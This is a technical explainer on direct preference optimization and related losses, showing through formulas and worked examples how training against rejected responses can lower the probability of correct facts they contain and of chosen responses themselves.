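# How preference training suppresses correct content in rejected responses, and how to prevent it

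## What a preference pair teaches, and why rejected responses contain correct content

Preference optimization is a late stage in the training of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. For each prompt, the training data contain a better answer (the chosen response) and a worse one (the rejected response), and training makes the model more likely to produce the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Developers use it to improve a model's writing, teach it when to refuse a request, and reduce hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. Most rejected responses contain correct facts or reasoning steps alongside the errors, but the usual training method lowers the probability of the response as a whole.

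### Tokens and log-probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 make a response with probability 0.1. For a response of several hundred tokens the product is vanishingly small, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probabilities of the three tokens are −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39, and they add up to −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1. In symbols, for a prompt *x* and a response *y* of *T* tokens:

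$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π_θ is the model, θ stands for its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), *y_t* is token *t* of the response, and *y_{<t}* is all the tokens before it.

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining on a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to reproduce given responses to prompts by raising the log-probability of each token in those responses. Preference training also includes examples for the model to move away from, which SFT lacks.

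### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method now known as DPO. Developers had until then trained a separate reward model on human comparisons and used reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high scores. DPO drops both steps and applies a single loss, a number that training tries to make small, directly to the pairs. The loss compares the model with a reference model, π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the model from which preference training starts, usually the SFT model. The shift of a response *y* measures how far training has raised or lowered it since the start:

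$$s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Write *y_w* for the chosen response and *y_l* for the rejected one. The margin Δ is the shift of the chosen response minus the shift of the rejected one, and with β as a number that the developers set, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)\right], \qquad \Delta = s(y_w) - s(y_l)$$

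The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and 𝔼 is an average over the pairs in the dataset. The loss falls whenever the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The chosen response doesn't have to become more likely in absolute terms, and it sometimes becomes less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement.

To lower the loss, training moves the parameters against its gradient, the direction of steepest increase. For a single pair the gradient is

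$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\right]$$

The factor σ(−βΔ) reduces a pair's effect on the model as the margin Δ grows. At the start, the model and the reference model are identical, so Δ is zero and the factor is one half. At β = 0.1, the setting in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the factor falls to about 0.12 once Δ reaches 20, and the pair has roughly a quarter of its initial effect. At β = 0.01, Δ would have to reach 200 for the same reduction. A smaller β therefore allows the model to move further from the reference model.

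Everything in front of the square brackets is a single number, computed from the whole pair, that multiplies every token's term inside them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also stresses, in its account of DPO, that no token position drops out of the calculation. A judgment about a whole response therefore pushes the probability of each of its tokens up if the response was chosen and down if it was rejected. The downward push is the negative gradient.

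Tokens with equal coefficients can have unequal effects, as Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*. A token's effect depends partly on how confidently the model already predicts it. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) give the size of the gradient at the model's output as 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the token's probability. A token at 0.3 therefore contributes 1.4, seventy times the 0.02 contributed by a token at 0.99. This means that a fact the model predicts with near certainty is somewhat better protected at first than one it only half knows.

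### An example pair

Suppose a prompt asks who wrote "No man is an island", and in which work. The chosen response is "John Donne wrote it in Devotions upon Emergent Occasions. He was Dean of St Paul's." The rejected response is "John Donne wrote it in the Holy Sonnets. He was Dean of St Paul's. The passage continues 'every man is a piece of the continent'."

The line comes from the *Devotions*, a prose work by the author of the *Holy Sonnets*, which are poems. The rejected response gets the writer right but the book wrong, and its other two sentences are true. It contains four kinds of content.

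| Kind of content | Words in the rejected response | Place in the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prefix | "John Donne wrote it in" | Same words, after the same text |
| Error | "the Holy Sonnets" | Absent |
| Correct content shared after the divergence point | "He was Dean of St Paul's." | Same words, after different text |
| Correct content found only in the rejected response | "The passage continues 'every man is a piece of the continent'." | Absent |

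The divergence point is the first token at which the two responses differ, here "the" in one and the opening of "Devotions" in the other. The error takes up three of the rejected response's twenty-five words, but the loss contains a term for all twenty-five. Words that appear in both responses also have terms with the opposite sign, so a term on the rejected side doesn't necessarily produce a net push down. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes how this creates a conflict when the same token appears in different contexts, because training pushes its probability up after one text and down after the other. The quotation about the continent appears only in the rejected response, so the pair has no term that pushes its probability up.

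### Where mixed responses come from

Such mixtures result from how developers usually build pairs. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the SFT model writes both answers to a prompt and human labelers mark the one they prefer. Because both answers draw on the same model's knowledge and habits of phrasing, they tend to have much in common. Some recent projects replace the human labelers with another model. The Index developers, for example, scored sampled responses to writing prompts with their own reward model and paired them by score. In both cases the label covers the whole response, so a label preferring the *Devotions* answer doesn't record that the title was the reason.

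In *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an annotation model checked each sentence of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to 177 knowledge questions. It labelled 461 sentences correct and 476 incorrect, an average of between two and three of each per answer. These totals don't show how the errors were distributed across answers, but Gu and colleagues treat responses that mix true and false sentences as the common case.

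Taking responses from elsewhere can make preference training less effective. Gu and colleagues trained the Llama model with their modified version of DPO. Pairs sampled from that model raised its factuality score from 49.2% to 77.5%, while pairs from InternLM2-7B raised it only to 59.4%. In a third run, they gave the Llama model a reference document when it wrote the chosen responses but not the rejected ones, and the score fell to 39.4%, below the starting point.

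Some developers deliberately build pairs from models of unequal strength, an approach called delta learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B made the Olmo model worse, but the same traces were useful as chosen responses when paired with much weaker ones. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the rejected traces in the resulting dataset come from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about one fiftieth the size. Errors are presumably more frequent in those traces, but a small model still gets plenty of arithmetic and common knowledge right, and the loss includes a term that lowers the probability of that correct content too.

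A raw count of overlapping tokens would exaggerate the problem, though. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, Saini and colleagues found that 69 token types accounted for 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the overlap between the two responses in a pair. The most frequent types in such data are words like "the" and "of", punctuation, and line breaks, so much of what two responses share is grammar and layout rather than knowledge.

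### The concern, and three different outcomes

Over many thousands of pairs, preference training may discourage true statements because they happened to appear in rejected responses. In the Donne pair, training against a wrong title also trains against a correct quotation. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the effect may spread to other prompts. If it accumulates, the model could become better at imitating the chosen responses and worse at stating things it had right before.

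Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, measured an extreme case. They first trained a model on documents about a set of facts, then built pairs with a reference answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. On AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change over time, a judge model rated 85.2% of the rejected answers factually correct. DPO on these pairs cut accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%, and accuracy also fell on two other base models. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, about two thirds of the rejected answers were correct. DPO at the learning rate of the original DPO paper lowered accuracy from 56.2% to 52.8% at best, while gentler settings left it about the same.

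Unlike the Donne pair, most of these pairs had a rejected answer that was correct as a whole. Their chosen answers also followed a fixed style that the model's own answers did not. Style accounts for some of the damage, since a variant of DPO that corrects only for length reached 57.3% on QuALITY. The strongest evidence that the penalty on correct answers mattered comes from a loss that reverses the preference wherever the rejected answer is correct and uses a weight to cancel the difference in style. With the same reference answers as chosen responses, this loss reached 0.982 on AToKE.

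A fall in accuracy, or in the probability of a true sentence, can mean several things, the mildest being that the model is less likely to use one particular wording. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed that different strings for the same concept, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a fixed amount of probability. "He was Dean of St Paul's" can lose probability to "Donne served as Dean of St Paul's Cathedral" while the model still gives the fact when asked. A drop in a rejected response's log-probability does not by itself show anything worse than this change in wording.

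A fact can also become harder to elicit. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) distinguishes between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model *encodes* a fact if it gives the right answer more than half the time in at least one context that resembles its pretraining text, such as the source passage cut off just before the answer. It *knows* the fact only if it also meets that threshold on each of four questions that vary in phrasing and direction. Among 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95 to 98%, but without step-by-step thinking they could not recall 25 to 33%. By these definitions, a model still encodes Donne's sentence but no longer knows it if it can complete the sentence inside the original passage but no longer produces it when a user asks what comes after "No man is an island".

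A fact is lost when no context can bring it back. This is the most serious outcome and the hardest to establish, since a better prompt may always exist. *Knowing but Not Saying* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a drop in scores can be mistaken for loss. After SFT on medical exam questions, the share of general-knowledge questions that a Llama model answered with an exact match fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. The researchers examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before training but missed afterwards. In 77.3% of them, the answer was too wordy or had the wrong format for the scoring rule, and a prompt with four worked examples recovered 90.0% of the 300. This result is a reason to interpret such drops carefully, but it doesn't estimate the effect of DPO because the model was trained with SFT.

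Researchers disagree about whether preference training changes the knowledge a model stores or mainly how often the model produces that knowledge. Yamamoto and Kawahara write the chance of a correct answer as the chance that the model has stored the fact, multiplied by the chance that it produces the fact once stored. They argue that DPO mainly changes the second factor, because β keeps the best solution to the DPO objective close to the reference model, which under mild assumptions limits how far stored knowledge can change. The limit no longer holds if training runs far past that solution. Gu and colleagues conclude instead that factuality training alters the knowledge inside the model. When they sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the most factual one, the trained model's lead over the original shrank from 23 points with a single answer to 13 points with 256, but did not disappear.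 However, all 256 answers test recall under the same phrasing of the question, so a change in access to stored facts would explain the remaining lead about as well as a change in storage.

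## Working out which shared tokens are pushed down

When the same token appears in both responses, the DPO gradient contains one term that raises its probability and one that lowers it. If the text before the token is identical in both responses, both terms act on the same probability, and the net effect is the difference between them. If the text differs, the terms act on two separate probabilities, and the outcome depends on how much changing one also changes the other.

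### The net-push rule

Take a token *v* that follows the same text *c* in both responses, where *c* includes the prompt. A preference loss gives the token's term some coefficient *a* in the chosen response and *b* in the rejected one. Both terms contain the same gradient, so a training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$a\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid c) - b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid c) = (a-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid c)$$

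The difference *a* − *b* is the token's net push. A positive value raises the token's probability and a negative value lowers it. The factor that multiplies the whole pair, βσ(−βΔ) in DPO, changes the size of the push but never its sign.

In plain DPO both coefficients are 1, so the net push on a shared prefix is 1 − 1 = 0. The log-probabilities lead to the same result. Let *u* be the shared prefix and *r_w* and *r_l* the remainders of the chosen and rejected responses. The log-probability of each response is the log-probability of the prefix plus that of the remainder given the prefix, and the shifts add up in the same way:

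$$\Delta = \left[s(u) + s(r_w)\right] - \left[s(u) + s(r_l)\right] = s(r_w) - s(r_l)$$

The prefix drops out of the margin, and therefore out of the loss. In the Donne pair, the prefix is "John Donne wrote it in". Suppose the log-probabilities move as follows during training:

| Part | Reference model | After training | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prefix | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Rest of the chosen response | −9 | −8 | +1 |
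| Rest of the rejected response | −14 | −16 | −2 |

The chosen response as a whole stays at −11 and the rejected response falls from −16 to −19, so the margin is 3, the same as the difference between the two remainders. If the prefix had fallen to −10 instead, the chosen and rejected responses would have shifted by −7 and −10, and the margin would still be 3. DPO therefore neither penalizes nor protects the correct name "John Donne" in this pair.

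The cancellation is exact because these models process text from left to right, so later words can't affect the computation for earlier ones. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (Wang and Hegde, 2024) uses this property to avoid repeated computation. Standard implementations process the prompt twice, once for each response, even though its activations are the same both times. Processing it once made training 1.1 to 1.5 times faster on common datasets with no effect on convergence. The same reasoning applies to any opening words the responses share.

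*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives the cancellation for structured records, where a chosen and a rejected output may differ in a single label. They regard it as a gap in DPO because, if the SFT model is unsure of a correct token before the two outputs diverge, DPO doesn't push that token's probability up, and the uncertainty can persist.

A net push of zero means the loss has no direct effect on the prefix's probability, but updates caused by later words or by other pairs can still change it, because all tokens share the model's parameters. Removing the prefix from both sides of a plain DPO loss, as *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) does, leaves the gradient unchanged, because the prefix's terms already cancel.

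### Length normalization breaks the cancellation

Under plain DPO, a long response contributes more terms than a short one and can dominate the update. Many developers therefore divide each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, built a loss on this average. With *T_w* and *T_l* as the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{T_w}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T_l}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

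SimPO has no reference model, and γ is a target that the chosen response's lead should exceed. Neither change affects the cancellation. The division does, because a token now has the coefficient 1/*T_w* on the chosen side and 1/*T_l* on the rejected side. The net push on a shared prefix becomes

$$\frac{1}{T_w} - \frac{1}{T_l}$$

With a chosen response of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 100, this is 0.005 − 0.01 = −0.005, a push down. If the lengths are swapped, it is +0.005, a push up. The two terms cancel only when the responses are the same length. In the first case, the model can lower its loss by making the common opening less likely, which teaches it nothing about why one response was better.

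A token that appears only in the rejected response has a coefficient of −1/*T_l*. When the chosen response is longer, each token in the shared prefix receives a fraction 1 − *T_l*/*T_w* of that penalty. The fraction is one half when the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, and about 9% when they have 110 and 100. It approaches 1 as the chosen response grows much longer than the rejected one.

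The loss doesn't push down the shared prefix in the Donne pair. Counting words as tokens, the chosen response has 15 and the rejected one 25, so the prefix gets 1/15 − 1/25, or about +0.027. If the chosen response had continued for another paragraph, the same loss would have lowered the probability of "John Donne", which is half of the correct answer.

Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model but divides both shifts by length, so the same formula applies. *Olmo 3* and *Limite 1B* (2026) both describe training with this loss at β = 5. At the start of training, when σ is 0.5, the pair with a 200-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected response gives each prefix token a coefficient of 5 × 0.5 × (−0.005) = −0.0125. A token found only in the rejected response gets −0.025. Under plain DPO at β = 0.1, these coefficients would be 0 and −0.05. The prefix penalty is modest for any one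 pair. Across a dataset, pairs with longer chosen responses push common openings down and pairs with longer rejected responses push them up, so the downward pushes on frequent openings accumulate if chosen responses are usually longer.

Some datasets have such imbalances. Meng and colleagues describe a strong length bias in the pairs they used for Mistral-Base, but comparable lengths in the pairs for Mistral-Instruct. Length normalization often helps, though. When they removed it from SimPO, Mistral-Base's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that, of plain DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO, only the last improved on the starting model overall. Overall scores like these don't isolate the push on the prefix, which is a side effect of normalization.

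A loss can correct for length without this side effect. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares the terms of ten preference losses. One of them, R-DPO, subtracts a penalty based on the difference in length instead of dividing by length. The penalty is constant for each pair, so both coefficients stay equal and the prefix still cancels.

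Editing a correct output to make a rejected one can create a length difference. Fodeh and colleagues make some of their rejected outputs by deleting one record from a correct list. Suppose the correct list has 300 tokens and the deleted record has 40. With length normalization and equal token weights, each token before the deletion is pushed down about 13% as strongly as a token found only in the rejected output, even though the records before the deletion are correct and identical in both outputs. If the rejected output has an invented extra record instead, the shared tokens before it are pushed up. Fodeh and colleagues' method also includes a term that raises the probability of chosen tokens the model is unsure of, which would offset part of the downward push.

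### Changing only the rejected side

A natural way to protect correct content is to mask it or reduce its weight in the rejected response. If the chosen response keeps its full weight, the upward and downward pushes on a shared prefix no longer cancel. With a weight *w* between 0 and 1 on the rejected copy, the net upward push is 1 − *w*. Masking sets *w* to 0, so the prefix receives the full upward push of a chosen token, much as in SFT, except that the push fades as the margin grows.

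This is desirable in the Donne pair, because the prefix names the right author, but less so when both responses open with the same mistake. Plain DPO ignores a shared mistake, whereas a loss that reduces only the rejected side's contribution reinforces it, as SFT on a flawed response would. A mask based on fact-checking can avoid this by leaving the error unmasked in the rejected response, but automatic weights may not.

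The method of Dutulescu and colleagues, for example, gives every chosen token a weight of 1 and reduces a rejected token's weight when its gradient points in a similar direction to that of the chosen response. The formula passes a score between −1 and 1 through the logistic function, so the rejected tokens' weights fall between about 0.27 and 0.73. A shared prefix token is therefore always pushed up, by a net amount between about 0.27 and 0.73. The net push is probably above 0.5 in most cases, because the chosen response's gradient includes the prefix token's own gradient and the two will tend to align. This holds whether the opening is true or false.

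The same arithmetic affects how to interpret one of their controls. To check whether a smaller penalty was enough by itself, they gave every rejected token the same weight of 0.489. Writing *g_w* and *g_l* for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, the direction of the update is

$$g_w - w\,g_l = w\,(g_w - g_l) + (1-w)\,g_w$$

The first term on the right is the DPO direction and the second is the SFT direction for the chosen response. With *w* = 0.489, the control is about half of each. At β = 0.002, where standard DPO lost almost all of its performance, the control averaged 45.73 across eleven benchmarks, against 47.82 for the full method. Dutulescu and colleagues attribute the control's stability to the smaller negative update. The added SFT component could also explain some of the stability, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A control that reduced the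 weights on both sides equally would have kept the net update on the prefix at zero.

### Correct content after the divergence point

"He was Dean of St Paul's" appears in both Donne responses, but it follows the *Devotions* in one and the *Holy Sonnets* in the other. The model computes a separate probability for "Dean" in each place. Training raises the probability after the *Devotions* and lowers the one after the *Holy Sonnets*, but both depend on the same parameters, so each change also affects the other probability.

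Let *g_w* and *g_l* now stand for the gradients of the log-probability of "Dean" after the chosen text and after the rejected text. A small step in plain DPO moves the parameters by *C*(*g_w* − *g_l*), where *C* is a positive number that combines the learning rate and the pair's common factor. Considering only this word's own terms, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\text{chosen copy: } C\left(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right), \qquad \text{rejected copy: } C\left(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\right)$$

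The dot product *g_w* · *g_l* is large when the gradients are long and point the same way. Cosine similarity measures direction alone, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for unrelated ones. A few invented cases show the range of outcomes, with changes in units of *C*:

| Cosine similarity | Size of chosen gradient | Size of rejected gradient | Change in chosen copy | Change in rejected copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
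| 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 | +2.2 | +0.8 |

When the gradients are unrelated, the model learns to write the sentence after the right title and to avoid it after the wrong one. When they are nearly equal, almost nothing changes. The fourth case is the worrying one because the word loses probability after both titles. This can happen when the model is less sure of the word after the rejected text. If "Dean" has a probability of 0.9 after the right title and 0.8 after the wrong one, the gradient at the model's output is 0.2 on the chosen side and 0.4 on the rejected side, so the rejected gradient outweighs the chosen one.

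For stored knowledge, the most important context is often a third one, such as a user asking what office Donne held. If *h* is the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability there, the pair changes that log-probability by about *C*(*h* · *g_w* − *h* · *g_l*). The answer becomes less likely if its gradient overlaps more with the rejected copy's gradient than with the chosen copy's. The words of the pair alone don't determine which overlap is larger.

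In a small experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, on pairs of responses that labelled the sentiment of a short message, and measured the similarity between the two responses' gradients. In one set, the responses were "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "Negative" as the first word. These responses share no prefix, yet their gradients had a positive cosine similarity, which was higher than with the shorter ending "sentiment". With no ending, the similarity soon became negative. Identical words after the point where two responses diverge therefore produce overlapping gradients. Yuan and colleagues call this effect gradient entanglement at the level of whole responses. Their pairs differ by only one word, and similarity is presumably lower when the surrounding text differs more, as it does in most chat data.

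When two structured outputs differ by a single wrong label, the brackets and field names after it are the same in both but follow different text. Fodeh and colleagues note that these tokens' contributions to the update therefore need not cancel. In two datasets of such records, the tokens that determine whether an output is correct made up only 20.0% and 13.4% of the total, so much of the update can go to tokens that have nothing to do with the error.

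*InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) attributes falls in the chosen response's probability to a very large gradient on the rejected response, combined with tokens that both responses contain. Under plain DPO, only shared tokens after the divergence point can contribute to this directly, because the terms for a shared prefix cancel exactly. The paper also argues that the rejected gradient becomes extremely large as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, but at the model's output the gradient for a single token never exceeds 2.

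The quotation about the continent has no counterpart in the chosen response, so its net push in plain DPO is 0 − 1 = −1, the same as the wrong title's.

### Whether cancelling gradients suppress anything

Li and colleagues give a different account of the problem with shared tokens. When a token follows different text in the two responses, it receives an upward signal in the preferred response and a downward signal in the rejected one. Because both copies depend on the same parameters, these signals may cancel. As the contexts become more alike, the gradients become nearly equal and the token's contribution to the update approaches zero. Li and colleagues conclude that DPO has difficulty updating the model at these positions, which slows training and makes it harder for the model to distinguish good responses from bad ones.

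When two responses begin with the same text, the tokens in that shared prefix contribute exactly zero to the gradient. The model therefore learns nothing directly from them, so their probabilities aren't suppressed. Little is lost, because a word that follows the same text in both responses gives no evidence about which response was better. Li and colleagues' remedy reduces the weight of words that the two responses share. If it gives both copies of a prefix token the same small weight, their contributions still cancel.

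After the divergence point, the damage occurs when gradients don't fully cancel. In the fourth case of the table above, the gradients point in nearly the same direction but differ in size, and the remainder pushes both copies down. Li and colleagues' approximation excludes this case because it assumes that the sizes match as well. They also extend their conclusion to shared tokens in general, but when the contexts are very different, the gradients may hardly overlap, and each copy then moves in its intended direction.

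Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not track the gradients of shared words during training and leave this to future work. Their reweighted training scored higher than DPO on benchmarks, but this doesn't confirm that cancellation was the reason.

### The four kinds of content compared

The table below gives the coefficients for each kind of content in the Donne pair. In the last column, rejected copies of correct words have weight *w* (0 under full masking), while the error and the whole chosen response keep weight 1.

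| Kind of content | Plain DPO | Length-normalized loss | One-sided masking or down-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prefix | 1 − 1 = 0; no direct push | 1/*T_w* − 1/*T_l*; down if the chosen response is longer, up if it is shorter | 1 − *w*; up, as in SFT |
| Error | −1; down | −1/*T_l*; down | −1; down |
| Correct content shared after the divergence point | +1 after the chosen text, −1 after the rejected text; result depends on the similarity and size of the gradients | +1/*T_w* and −1/*T_l*; the shorter response has more weight per token | +1 and −*w*; under full masking, only the upward push remains |
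| Correct content found only in the rejected response | −1; down | −1/*T_l*; down | −*w*; down less, or no direct push under full masking |

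## Why the chosen response can lose probability as well

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall while both lose probability. The lost probability must then go to other responses, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that the loss doesn't control which ones.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named and defined likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. Displacement is *benign* if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and *catastrophic* if they are substantially worse. In the Donne pair, a shift from "John Donne wrote it in Devotions upon Emergent Occasions" to "It comes from Donne's Devotions" would be benign, while a shift to "Ernest Hemingway wrote it" would be catastrophic.

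### How the penalty reaches the chosen response

Both responses depend on the same parameters, so penalizing the rejected response can also lower the probability of the chosen one. For example, a model might have two parameters, A and B. Raising A by one unit adds 3 to the log-probability of the chosen response and 5 to that of the rejected one. Raising B by one unit adds 1 to the log-probability of the chosen response and doesn't change that of the rejected one. The gradients are therefore (3, 1) for the chosen response and (5, 0) for the rejected one.

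DPO moves the parameters along the difference between the gradients, which is (−2, +1). It lowers A, because A helps the rejected response more than the chosen one, and raises B. The chosen response's log-probability changes by 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5 and the rejected one's by 5 × (−2) = −10. The gap widens by 5, as intended, but the chosen response becomes less likely.

The approximation used earlier for the word "Dean" also holds for whole responses. From it, Yuan and colleagues derive a condition for each response, with *g_w* and *g_l* as the gradients of the two log-probabilities:

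$$\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\ \text{rises if}\ \ g_w \cdot g_l < \lVert g_w \rVert^2, \qquad \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\ \text{falls if}\ \ g_w \cdot g_l < \lVert g_l \rVert^2$$

In the example, the dot product of 15 is greater than the chosen gradient's squared length of 10 but less than the rejected gradient's 25, so both responses lose probability. If the two gradients were swapped, the chosen response would change by +10 and the rejected one by +5. Both would gain probability, which is a problem for developers who want to eliminate an unsafe response. Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected gradient is often longer. When they used DPO to train models on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities tended to fall together.

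### Pairs that differ in only a few words

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues gave an early warning about overlapping pairs in *Smaug* (2024). According to Razin and colleagues, *Smaug* showed in controlled settings that DPO can lower the chosen response's probability when it differs from the rejected one by only a few edits. The analysis in *Smaug* assumes that the correct next word is more likely after the chosen text than after the rejected text, which is plausible if an earlier error makes the rest of a sentence harder to predict.

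Yuan and colleagues use the same assumption to work out how the probability changes at each position when two responses of equal length differ in one token. It doesn't change before that token, because the terms cancel. The differing token becomes more likely in the chosen response, but every shared token after it becomes less likely.

A simplified case with two possible words at each position shows roughly how large these changes are. If the right and wrong words start out equally likely, the right word's log-probability rises by 1 in units of the step size. Suppose a later shared word has a probability of 0.9 after the right word and 0.8 after the wrong one. Its log-probability in the chosen response falls by 0.02, so more than fifty such words would be needed to outweigh the gain. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, it falls by 0.24, and five such words are enough. The formula applies the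 update from each copy of the shared word to the other copy in full, so it probably overstates the effect when the surrounding texts differ more.

The chosen responses in their GPT-2 experiment on sentiment labels fit this pattern. They gained probability when the label was the whole response, lost some when both responses ended in "sentiment", and lost more with the longer ending.

A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and gives each word a single probability wherever it appears, shows how far this can go. Suppose the vocabulary has four words, all with probability 0.25. The chosen response consists of the right word and two shared words, and the rejected response of the wrong word and the same two shared words. The terms for the shared words cancel, so DPO only raises the right word's score and lowers the wrong word's by the same amount:

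| | Start | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right word | 0.250 | 0.444 | 0.776 |
| Wrong word | 0.250 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| Each shared word | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.105 |
| Chosen response | 0.0156 | 0.0219 | 0.0086 |
| Rejected response | 0.0156 | 0.0055 | 0.0002 |

The chosen response gains probability at first, then drops below its starting point. As the right word takes up more of the fixed total probability, less remains for the shared words, which the chosen response also contains. A real language model can avoid this problem by raising a word's probability in one context without raising it everywhere, but only to the extent that it represents the contexts differently.

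The loss doesn't prevent this decline. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and the model can adjust each response's probability separately. The loss approaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses' probabilities approach zero and the chosen responses keep some probability, however small. A model can therefore approach the minimum while giving nearly all its probability to responses that never appeared in training. In this setting, β affects how quickly training approaches such a solution but doesn't rule it out.

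With a single label per pair, the preference appears certain, so the loss can keep falling as the margin grows without limit. This weakens Yamamoto and Kawahara's argument that β keeps the best solution close to the reference model. Developers normally stop training long before that extreme, so this result doesn't show where a typical run ends.

### When the representations are similar

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can happen even when the two responses share no words. Their explanation starts from the last step of a model's computation. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, called an unembedding, and the dot product of the two lists is the token's score, or logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

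When a pair consists of two single tokens, DPO moves the hidden embedding toward the chosen token's unembedding and away from the rejected token's. Suppose the unembeddings have two components, with these invented values:

| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit per unit step | Probability before | Probability after half a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | (−2, 1) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
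| "Never" (rejected) | (−3, −1) | −5 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| "Yes" | (2, 1) | +4 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

The hidden embedding moves along the difference between "No" and "Never", which is (1, 2). Both tokens express denial, so the subtraction removes most of what makes "No" negative. The remaining direction matches "Yes" better than "No". Training also changes the unembeddings, which helps the chosen token, so whether "No" loses probability depends on which effect is larger.

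To test this, Razin and colleagues used Persona, a dataset of statements that a model can agree or disagree with in one word. They trained each model to give the preferred word, then ran DPO separately on each of ten randomly chosen prompts. The table shows the chosen word's average probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained |
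|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mostly forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |

The largest fall, in the last row, was benign because the probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". The harmful shifts occurred when the chosen and rejected words had similar meanings. Results were similar without the initial SFT and with IPO, another preference loss, in place of DPO. These experiments use one prompt at a time, so they show that the mechanism exists but give little evidence of how large its effect is in an ordinary training run.

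### The CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let *H_w* be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and *H_l* the same sum for the rejected response. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

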